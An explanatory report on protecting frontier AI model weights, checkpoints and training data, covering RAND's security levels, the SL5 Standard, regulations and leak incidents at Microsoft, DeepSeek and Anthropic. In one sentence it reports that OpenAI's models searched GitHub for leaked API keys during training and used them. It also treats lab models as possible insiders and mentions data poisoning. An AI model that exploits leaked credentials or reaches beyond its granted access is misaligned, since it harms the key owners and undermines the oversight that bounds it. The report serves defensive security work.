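# Securing the storage of frontier AI training data and model weights

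## What is stored, where it is kept and who can reach it

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, is stored as a set of computer files. The companies that develop these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called labs. A lab's training corpus is the stored text, images, code and human-made examples from which a model learns. The weights are the numbers the model has learned, and anyone with the weights file, the right software and enough computing power can run the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the lab saves during training, often with the extra data needed to resume training.

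Most of the security debate concerns the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the nonprofit research organisation RAND explained that the weights file condenses everything expensive about a model, including the data, the research and thousands of years' worth of chip time. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief who takes the finished file avoids those costs. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and would need to know its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND thought a thief might work that out from the file.

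A lab's research ideas are also valuable, but securing them is a different problem. RAND pointed out in a follow-up report that a lab can gather its weights on a few secured servers, while ideas exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

### One model's life

Engineers first collect raw text from web crawls, books and code repositories, then clean it, remove duplicates and split it into tokens. Much of this happens in object storage, a type of cloud storage that holds files in containers called buckets. The fullest public description of a lab's set-up is Microsoft's *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure Blob Storage* (2025), a marketing piece that is fairly concrete and quotes the manager of OpenAI's supercomputing storage team. OpenAI's raw data goes into Microsoft's object store, where programs clean it. The prepared text then goes to clusters of GPUs, the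 chips that do most AI computing.

Training then runs on thousands of those chips for weeks or months. Every few minutes, OpenAI's system writes a checkpoint back to the object store. If hardware fails, the run resumes from the latest one. Researchers also go back to an older checkpoint, change a setting and train forward again to compare the results, so keeping some of the old ones is useful.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that weights change constantly during training and stay inside a few tightly managed clusters, whereas a finished model is sent out in stable copies to rented machines, which keep it loaded for long periods while they answer users. Semafor reported in October 2025 that Anthropic's model Claude was running on a million Amazon chips across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Most of the chips served users, and some of them switched to training runs in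 the evening, so a guarded training cluster and a busy public service are not always in separate buildings. In April 2026 Anthropic announced more capacity in Asia and Europe.

Copies also end up in less obvious places. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model had been installed on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified government network. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on protecting AI labs, mentioned that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected labs to phase this out.

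### How big the files are

Labs rarely publish the size of their best models, so this section uses an example model with one trillion parameters (learned numbers). Labs commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so the weights would take up 2 terabytes (TB), or 2 trillion bytes.

A checkpoint is much larger than the weights alone because it also stores the records of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. In *TierCheck*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that, for each 2-byte weight, a common training method also stores a more precise 4-byte copy and two running averages of past corrections, at 4 bytes each. The total is 14 bytes, seven times the size of the weight alone. *LLMTailor* (2026) also reports that a full checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), training cannot restart properly without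 the optimizer's records, so a lab cannot drop them to save space.

The usual rule of thumb for the corpus is about four bytes of English text per token, which *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) derives from an average of four characters per token.

| File | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 trillion parameters × 2 bytes | 2 TB |
| Checkpoint that can resume training | 1 trillion parameters × 14 bytes | 14 TB |
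| Training corpus, text only | 15 trillion tokens × 4 bytes | 60 TB |

Real files are somewhat smaller. *FineWeb*, a public corpus from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, holds 15 trillion tokens in 44 TB. That is a little under 3 bytes per token, probably because the files are compressed. Weights can shrink far more. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 TB, or about 0.56 bytes per parameter. At that rate the trillion-parameter model would take up roughly 560 GB, so 2 TB is a high estimate of how much data a thief would have to copy.

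The finished weights are the most valuable file and also the smallest. A thief who only wants to use the model needs just 2 of every 14 bytes in a checkpoint. But every checkpoint contains a complete set of weights, and one from the last days of a training run may be nearly as good as the finished model. A lab that saved a 14 TB checkpoint every ten minutes would write about 2,000 TB a day, and would have to delete most of it or guard it all.

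The large size of frontier weights helps the defender at the edge of the network. RAND counted it as an advantage because it makes copying easier to notice or block. That advantage mostly disappears inside the data centre. OpenAI's storage can move 10 terabits per second, according to Microsoft, which is enough to transfer the example's 2 TB of weights in under two seconds. OpenAI's total holdings run to exabytes, and one exabyte is half a million times the size of those weights. A copy that would stand out on its way to the internet looks like ordinary traffic when it moves between storage and chips.

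The training corpus is the largest of the files and in one respect the least secret. Much of it comes from public websites or commercial sellers, as RAND noted, so a rival can gather something similar. The parts that a lab has paid people to write are harder for a rival to reproduce.

### What a defender is trying to prevent

Security specialists split their work into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read a file. In a typical breach, someone copies the weights. The original stays in place and works as before, so the lab may not notice.

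Integrity means that nobody alters a file without authority. It matters even for a training corpus that is largely public, because an attacker who can write to the bucket where the corpus is stored may add documents that teach the model a false fact or a hidden, unwanted behavior. Training then carries the flaw into the weights, where it is much harder to find.

Availability means that the right people can get at a file when they need it. Checkpoints are kept almost entirely for this purpose, so that training can resume after a failure. Han and colleagues report that 419 unexpected failures interrupted 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3, nearly eight a day. Had someone deleted the checkpoints, any one of those failures could have wiped out the whole run. According to Microsoft's account of OpenAI, lost training time can cost up to millions of dollars a day.

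All of these aims apply to every file. In a policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed counting both the exfiltration of weights (copying them out of the environment meant to contain them) and their malicious modification as critical safety incidents. Thiergart argued that sabotage becomes more tempting than theft as rival countries catch up, because a rival with an equally good model has less reason to steal one.

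Protecting data against loss can make it harder to protect against theft. TierCheck keeps checkpoint data in a machine's own memory, in a neighbouring machine and in remote storage, so that no single failure destroys everything. This is a sensible design against accidents, but it also gives an intruder more places to look.

### Encryption, and where it stops

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can restore it. The threats it protects against depend on where the data is.

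Encrypting data at rest, meaning data stored on a disk, protects it from someone who steals the disk or gets to the stored bytes without going through the storage service. Microsoft reports that the storage service automatically encrypts OpenAI's stored data and that OpenAI adds a second layer of encryption. The second layer protects the data from the cloud company only if the lab keeps that layer's key where the cloud company can't get it.

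Data in transit is data moving over a network, and encrypting it stops eavesdroppers from reading it. This protection often ends when the data reaches the server. Jain and colleagues write that, in ordinary set-ups, the link inside a server that carries weights from the main processor to the GPU is unencrypted.

Data is hardest to protect while it is in use. To produce each token of an answer, a GPU multiplies the user's input by the weights, and ordinary chips can do that arithmetic only on unencrypted numbers. So the server decrypts the weights when the service starts and loads them into the GPU's memory, where they stay readable for as long as the model is running. Encrypting them again between steps would be far too slow, because the GPU reads them again for every token. Confidential computing, a hardware technique that prevents the machine's operator from accessing data during processing,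 reduces this exposure but does not eliminate it.

### Permissions, tokens and keys

To open a checkpoint, a researcher first signs in to an identity service, usually with a password and a second proof such as a phone or a hardware key. The service returns an access token (unrelated to the tokens of text above), which is a string of characters that serves as proof of the holder's identity, normally for a limited time. The researcher's program sends this string with its request. The storage service checks that the token is valid and then looks up the permissions on the bucket, which might allow this person's role to read files but not to change or delete them. If both checks pass, the service fetches the encryption key, decrypts the file and sends it.

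This design has two weaknesses. Many access tokens work for anyone who presents them, so if someone pastes a token into a public web page, anyone who finds it can use it to gain access. Encryption at rest also doesn't stop a thief with a valid token, because the service decrypts the data before returning it. Labs therefore try to make tokens expire quickly, give each role only the permissions it needs, and require a second person to approve sensitive requests.

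According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI said in 2024 that it ran sign-ins through Microsoft's identity service, kept credentials in a key management service and built a tool called AccessManager to give staff narrow, temporary access. Several people had to approve changes to the infrastructure. The Financial Times later reported, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI also used biometric checks and let employees enter only the projects for which they had clearance.

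### Who can reach the files

RAND observed that most work with a model does not require unrestricted read access to its full weights. Many researchers and engineers can instead send questions through an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights. A lab can therefore let thousands of people use a model while very few are able to copy it.

Administrators are fewer and have more power because they set the permissions. An administrator can often grant access to anyone, including themselves, unless the system requires a second person's approval.

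Jain and colleagues write that a lab using a cloud provider controls the software but gives up physical control of the hardware. The cloud company owns the servers, cabling and switches, so a technician with no permissions on any storage bucket may still have physical access to the machine whose memory holds the weights. Counting authorised users therefore understates how many people could reach a model. For deployments abroad, OpenAI has promised continuous oversight of everyone with access to its models and systems.

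Software agents are the newest group. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by running code and using tools by itself, and inside a lab it may hold access tokens just as an employee does. According to Microsoft, agents send storage and database systems about ten times as many queries as human users. This gives security teams far more log entries to search for suspicious activity. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a partial shutdown in the company's research clusters after a security incident involving Hugging Face. OpenAI paused runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed them with stronger isolation and fewer standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when unused. A year earlier, Thiergart had recommended that labs treat their own models as a new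 type of insider.

Suppliers are the last group with access. Some write or label training examples, so they hold parts of the training data. Others test models before release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices.

People can use a model without having its weights, as a 2026 case shows. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, which lets a program send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among its most capable, and that the route stayed open for several weeks. No weights left the company, and Anthropic contained the problem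 within 90 minutes of hearing about it. A lab cannot contain the theft of a weights file in the same way, because the thief can copy the file and run it on machines the lab does not control. The lab's filters and account checks do not apply on those machines, and the thief can train the model further to remove the caution it learned in safety training.

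## The five security levels and the rules built on them

The terms SL3, SL4 and SL5 come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. The report ranks attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3 should be able to stop attackers up to OC3, and likewise for the other levels.

| Category | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget |
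|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100, in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
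| OC5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The categories describe operations, so one country can run operations in more than one category. RAND estimated that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. States also have advantages that a criminal gang could not buy with the same budget, such as legal cover and access to telephone and internet networks.

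Insiders are hard to place on the scale. A disgruntled researcher has far fewer resources than a gang with ten professionals and $1 million, but already has access that the gang would spend months trying to get. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against them takes a similar level of investment, although the defences only partly overlap.

### How attackers could reach the weights

RAND listed 38 methods of attack ("attack vectors") in nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and going around it. The other five cover weaknesses specific to AI software; eavesdropping and attacks on isolated networks; physical break-ins; attacks through suppliers; and human intelligence, which means spying through people.

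Attackers have used most of these methods somewhere. The breach of the password manager LastPass, for example, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed that flaw more than two years earlier. Some methods are cheap, and RAND pointed to a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

For each method, RAND estimated the chance that one operation in each category would succeed. The table gives four examples. A zero-day is a software flaw its maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists.

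| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using a zero-day | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

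RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with roughly SL1 defences, and counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. The scores are not the chances of stealing a model, because a gang that finds a zero-day may still have several more barriers to cross. The scores also describe the most capable attacker in each category, which matters most for OC3 because its members differ so much.

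Nine of the 38 methods are in the lowest feasibility band for everyone up to OC3 and become more feasible only for states. (The report's text gives the number as eight, but its table shows nine.) These methods include getting an agent hired, armed break-ins, and side-channel attacks, in which a spy works out secrets from a machine's electromagnetic signals, power use or timing. A company that worries only about criminals could reasonably ignore all nine.

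### How RAND turned attacks into levels

The estimates are expert judgements. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The experts gave estimates, commented on drafts and discussed the scores in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods. RAND then chose estimates that roughly matched the centre of expert opinion, but overruled anyone who called an attack infeasible when there were documented cases of it.

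The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about states, especially about side channels and how easily states can get large numbers of zero-days. The scale is therefore least reliable at its highest levels, where there is also the least public evidence. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

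RAND assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which the attack it counters has more than a 20 percent chance of success. For example, an attacker might invest in a lab and then use that position to get access. RAND estimated this attack's chance of success at no more than 20 percent for attackers up to OC3 and at 40–60 percent for OC4, so vetting investors first appears at SL4.

RAND then revised the lists with the experts, partly to add overlapping defences in case one fails. It called each finished list a benchmark, meaning an estimate of the minimum measures a system needs to reach the corresponding security level.

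### What each level adds

SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using modern devices and a reputable cloud provider, with multifactor sign-in, basic encryption and a log of who has accessed the weights. RAND considered it enough to stop only the most trivial attackers.

SL2 consists mostly of good industry practice, applied throughout the lab. The lab keeps weights only on servers, stores the encryption keys in a dedicated system, gives staff hardware keys for signing in and hires outsiders to test its defences. It also searches its network for stray copies of the weights. A lab does not meet SL2 if its researchers keep weights on their laptops, which Thiergart said still sometimes happened in 2025. SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks to a system that has reached this level.

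SL3 covers insiders, and this is where daily work starts to change. Nobody may read the weights directly, including people who are authorised to work with them. RAND suggested several alternatives:

- Staff use functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes in text and returns the model's answer.
- Staff run any code they like on a server that strictly limits how much data can come out. The total should be under 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour adds up to 3.5 gigabytes a year, less than 0.2 percent of a 2 TB model.
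- Staff work freely on an isolated network in a guarded room, and nobody carries storage devices in or out.

SL3 also limits how many people have each kind of access. RAND's figures are 100 for the servers with limited output, 50 for the isolated network and 20 for copying the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy, and at least two must approve any change to sensitive code. The machines that hold the weights do not run less-secure software and are not shared with other companies.

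These rules would disrupt research. RAND noted that many current practices break them, including the use of popular software for debugging and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), because that software gives users full access to the weights.

At SL4, the lab has to assume that attackers have many zero-days and techniques years ahead of public knowledge. It enforces the rules in hardware at the most important points, because software controls are no longer enough there. Physical devices limit the rate at which data can leave and protect the monitoring logs from tampering. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running. The lab bans personal devices near the equipment, periodically tests its employees' integrity and runs exercises in which people try to steal the weights. It also needs security staff who have experience of intelligence agencies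 and the authority to refuse other teams' requests for exceptions.

At SL5, the lab keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world. Everyone who enters the facility is supervised, including authorized people. The lab buys hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers or makes its own, and it requires mathematical proof that key hardware components work as designed. The model takes the same time to produce every answer, so an attacker can't learn anything from the timing. If a critical service fails, engineers may not connect an outside device to repair it, even if that means a longer outage.

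RAND also called for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who defeats one layer still faces the others.

The SL5 benchmark has a gap because a model that answers the public over the internet can't run on a completely isolated network. RAND therefore made an exception for production use and recommended research into special hardware to fill the gap. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could reach SL5 yet. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed SL5 facilities for running finished models and argued that existing technology was enough to build them.

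### What a level describes

RAND defined the levels for systems, and a lab has many systems, although people often talk about a whole lab being "at SL3". The 2024 report covered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public service and installation at another organisation. Security can differ between these settings.

The security level can also differ between types of secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scale to research ideas and gives separate levels to weights and ideas. A lab might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights.

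Copies of the same model can be stored at different security levels, and the model is only as secure against theft as its least protected copy. RAND pointed out that a thief can still take a less secure copy when the rest of the system is well protected. If a lab keeps a model's main weights in an SL4 vault and an ordinary checkpoint on an SL2 server, the model has SL2 protection against theft.

People also confuse a level's definition with its benchmark. The definition states which attackers the system stops, and the benchmark lists measures that should make this possible. A lab could complete the whole list and still be vulnerable because it set something up badly, or it could stop the same attackers with different measures. RAND warned that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme.

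It is hard to check directly whether a system meets its security level. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 by whether a system "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, but attaches no percentage to "likely", and SL2 and SL4 require stopping only most attempts. The SL5 definition is even weaker, requiring only that someone could plausibly claim the system stops most top-priority state operations.

The missing number matters because attackers can try again. Suppose a system stops 95 percent of OC4 operations and each attempt is independent. The chance that it stops ten in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. The chance that it stops 50 in a row is under 8 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because both the lab and the attacker can learn from a failed one, but a system that is likely to stop a single operation may not be likely to stop every attempt over a decade.

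A lab also cannot infer its security level from the absence of known thefts. According to RAND, most advanced attackers stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. The available evidence is indirect and consists of tests by skilled people who try to break in, inspections of how the lab has carried out each measure, and arguments about what the testers would have missed.

RAND's scores could also be too low. There may be attacks that security experts don't know about, and a state that has already built its tools can reuse them at little extra cost. The scores date from 2024, and RAND marked several methods as likely to change very fast, including tricking staff and every attack specific to AI. The analysis assumes a foreign attacker working in secret. A lab in a country whose own intelligence services carry out operations at home would find it much harder to defend itself.

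The experts had deeper disagreements about SL4 and SL5. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would stop every kind of attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever do much to hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether labs must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, and about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Almost everyone agreed on the value of confidential computing and of modern, well-run basic security.

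The levels are still useful for asking a lab which attackers it expects to stop, but they can't replace the details. RAND also looked only at the theft of weights, so the levels don't cover sabotage, poisoned training data or the loss of files.

### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed attempt to turn the top level into engineering requirements. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 whose technical group has about 100 members from labs, government and data centre companies. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft, came out in March 2026. The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to.

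The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay leaves the catalogue's text as it is and adds instructions for a particular use. For example, one SP 800-53 control requires two people to authorise certain commands, which each organisation chooses for itself. Thiergart and colleagues tell labs to concentrate on operations that involve protected models or their encryption keys, and require one of the two people to hold the lab's highest internal clearance. Organisations that already use SP 800-53 can see what SL5 would add.

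This first version covers ten of the catalogue's control families and only the measures that take years to prepare. Labs can change a password policy in a week, but they can't quickly add shielding to a finished building. Chip makers need years to design new security features, so a lab that wants to influence the design has to approach them early. Vetting staff is slow too. Thiergart and colleagues start with buildings, hardware and staff because a lab that waits until it needs SL5 won't have time to prepare them.

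They mainly have in mind a lab close to automating its own AI research. At that point, they argue, much of a model's value would come from internal research and less from selling access. This makes isolation more practical than for a public chatbot.

The design has two zones. The outer zone is a private network with no connection to outside networks, where staff and AI models can run experiments. Inside it are "weight enclaves", the only places where machines can reach the protected weights directly. Programmers can't write and run code interactively in an enclave and have to test and sign the code before bringing it in.

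Each enclave must be inside one building. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if all other defences fail. If a lab needs to send more data than the limit allows, someone has to carry it on encrypted storage devices.

The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified information. They have no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Double-door entrances stop one person from following another inside, and shielding keeps electromagnetic signals from leaking out. At least two people with the top clearance must be present at all times, and they escort everyone else.

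Some of these requirements go beyond RAND's work on weights. Thiergart and colleagues also want to prevent tampering and loss of access, and to protect the research, software, inputs and outputs that could help a rival. Like Thiergart's earlier talk, the draft treats a lab's own AI models as possible insiders, but this version has no measures specifically for them.

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's agents without government help. They require labs to screen all incoming data for content designed to corrupt a model, but admit that the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers.

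Links between distant sites are another unsolved problem. The draft connects sites using two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Even this might not stop a state. The limit on data leaving an enclave also makes it hard to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some forms of training could synchronise once a day using storage devices carried between sites. If that doesn't work, SL5 could rule out training across distant data centres.

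No law requires a lab to follow the draft. Its acknowledgements list senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI as contributors, but that does not show that they or their employers endorse the contents.

### What current rules require

The EU comes closest to requiring protection against particular attackers. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers they expect given what their models can do.

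That minimum resembles OC3, although the code does not set a RAND level. An appendix lists measures such as keeping a register of every place that holds unreleased weights. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same objectives. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance, and the Commission can impose fines.

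California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The law does not specify a security level or type of attacker, but it does require developers to follow the framework they publish. The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

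SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Its definition of these incidents includes the theft of weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If a spy copies a model and nobody is hurt, the theft does not meet that part of the definition, even though SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop this kind of attack.

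New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and also does not set a RAND level. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents within 72 hours, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees them.

NIST has drafted guidance on AI data centres, SP 800-239. Private companies have to follow publications in this series only when a law or contract requires it, as is often the case for government suppliers, and NIST does not inspect companies for compliance. RAND's levels borrow from existing rules of this kind. SL3 includes NIST's requirements for contractors that handle sensitive government information, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for top-secret material.

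### Four ways to enforce security

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven US systems for enforcing security rules in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that such a system needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, companies more often left gaps in their security. SB 53 has enforcement, but each company writes its own security requirements and no state inspector routinely checks them.

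The RAND team then compared four models for AI.

| Model | Who is covered | Who checks | Security | Compliance | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Government | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that sell to the federal government | Outside assessors | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that join | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
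| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to take part | No formal checks | Low | Low | Low |

Government-enforced standards would need a new law from Congress and a new institute in the Department of Commerce. Inspectors would visit labs, government hackers would test their defences, and regulators could suspend a company's operations. Mitch and colleagues thought this model had the best chance of introducing defences against states. It would also cost the industry the most, and they warned that strict rules could hold back innovation and keep small companies out.

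Voluntary schemes are limited because strict requirements drive companies away. Even federal purchasing has this problem, since a lab can decide that government contracts aren't worth the trouble. Industry certification has the weakest incentives of the three formal schemes, but companies that help write the rules might follow them more sincerely, and their engineers know which measures would work in practice.

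Mitch and colleagues did not recommend one scheme over the others. They argued that government enforcement and strict standards may be justified if policymakers believe that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter schemes make more sense if the risks are smaller. Even self-regulation could include some government help. They proposed giving labs more access to government programmes for vetting staff, which could help with a problem that Thiergart and colleagues doubt private companies can solve alone.

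## Misconfigured storage and leaked credentials

RAND's levels rank attackers by the effort they can put into breaking in. In many public incidents at AI companies, the company had left its data where outsiders could download it without breaking in. Security specialists call this exposure, and it usually results from a misconfiguration, a wrong setting that gives access to people who should not have it.

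An exposure leaves a file open to outsiders without anyone having to defeat a defence, and it becomes a theft only if someone takes a copy. A company can expose a file for years without anyone stealing it. Someone can also steal the file without the company ever finding out, because a download through an open link looks much like a legitimate one. A company that reports "no evidence of misuse" after an exposure may therefore have had no way to detect it.

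Leaked credentials are a borderline case. The data is access-controlled, but a working credential is publicly available. Using it may well be illegal, but it takes almost no skill.

### Common mistakes

Cloud storage lets the owner make a bucket public, which is useful for website images but exposes any private files in the same bucket. In October 2026, researchers at Cybernews found an exposed bucket belonging to the AI service 302.ai. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reported that it held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, and that nobody had confirmed any malicious access. At 22.7 TB, the bucket held over ten times as much data as the weights of a trillion-parameter model.

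A company can also keep its storage private but create a link that gives access to anyone who has it. Such a link may cover more files than its creator intended or stay valid for decades.

Databases and AI servers sometimes accept requests from anyone on the internet without a password. Researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, addresses where AI software answers requests. Only 2 percent had a standard web login in front of them, according to Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026). Some of the others may use a different kind of login or be public on purpose, so we can't tell from this figure how many were leaking anything sensitive.

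Programmers also publish code that contains secrets such as passwords and keys. Deleting a secret afterwards often doesn't help, because GitHub, the main site for sharing code, keeps earlier versions. The security firm GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure*. Companies are slow to cancel leaked secrets. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that over 64 percent still worked in January 2026. The firm sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has a commercial interest in these numbers.

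AI models can now search for leaked credentials themselves. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*, reported that OpenAI had disclosed cases in which its models looked for leaked keys and used them.

### The Microsoft storage link, 2020 to 2023

In July 2020, a team of Microsoft AI researchers who were sharing code and models for image recognition posted a link on GitHub for downloading the models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

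Three years later, while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage, the cloud security company Wiz found that the link opened the team's entire storage account. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that, besides the public models, the account held 38 TB of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and over 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

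The link used a shared access signature, or SAS token. To make one, a user chooses which files the link covers, what its holder may do with them and when it expires. The user's browser then fetches the storage account's master key and signs those choices with it. When someone opens the link, Azure checks the signature and grants the access the link specifies.

Azure keeps no record that this kind of link exists, because the signing happens on the user's computer. To an administrator inspecting the account, the storage appears private, and there is no way to list the links. Cancelling one means replacing the master key, which also cancels every other link signed with it. Administrators can log the use of links, but they must turn on logging separately for each account and pay extra for it.

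Microsoft's researchers only needed to let people read one set of models, but the link they published gave anyone who had it full control of the whole storage account. The link was due to expire on 5 October 2021, and the next day someone extended it to October 2051. An expiry date is supposed to make people check whether a link is still needed and safe, but the renewed link still gave full control of the account.

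Full control meant that anyone with the link could overwrite or delete files as well as read them. This also put people outside Microsoft at risk, because the project's instructions were to download a model and load it with a script, and the models were in a file format that can run code when opened. An attacker could have replaced a model with a version containing malicious code, which would have run on the computers of everyone who downloaded it from Microsoft's trusted page. An attacker could also have changed only the weights, which a scan for malicious software would have missed. Wiz described the code attack as a possibility and did not report that anyone had tried it.

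Microsoft cancelled the link on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it and almost three years after its researchers first published it. Microsoft (2023) said the private data came from two former employees, no customer data was exposed, and the mistake put no other internal services at risk. It did not say whether anyone besides Wiz had opened the private files. TechTarget quoted Wiz researcher Shir Tamari as saying practically anyone could have found and exploited the link.

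Microsoft's system for rescanning old code had flagged this link earlier, but the company wrongly dismissed the alert as a false positive. Trend Micro reported a similar mistake in another Microsoft link, which allowed writing and deleting.

Neither Microsoft nor Wiz mentioned frontier weights among the exposed files. The link gave access to the public image models. Anyone could already download these, so the risk was that someone would alter them.

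### DeepSeek's open database

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, became famous in January 2025 for R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. The security company Wiz then checked the lab's public systems and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password.

Wiz first listed about 30 web addresses under DeepSeek's domain. Most led to harmless pages such as the chatbot and its documentation. The researchers then checked for open ports (numbered entry points on a server) besides the two that websites normally use, and found two. These led to ClickHouse, a database program often used to store logs. It had a web page where any visitor could run commands.

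The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of internal systems. Visitors had full control of the database and, depending on how DeepSeek had set up the software, might also have been able to read passwords and other files from the server. Wiz looked only at the database's contents and did not test whether those files could be read.

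It isn't clear how long the database was open. The log entries dated from 6 January, but that doesn't establish when outsiders could first read them. Wiz published its findings at the end of the month (Fortune, 2025), after DeepSeek had secured the database.

Wiz did not report finding weights or training data. DeepSeek had already released R1's weights, so the bigger concern was that the secret keys and possible access to other files might have led to unreleased work.

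### Anthropic's two disclosures in March 2026

Anthropic accidentally published internal material twice within a week. In the first incident, an outside tool for managing its website made every uploaded file public unless staff set it to private, according to *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026). Anyone who knew how to query the system could therefore retrieve nearly 3,000 unpublished files without logging in.

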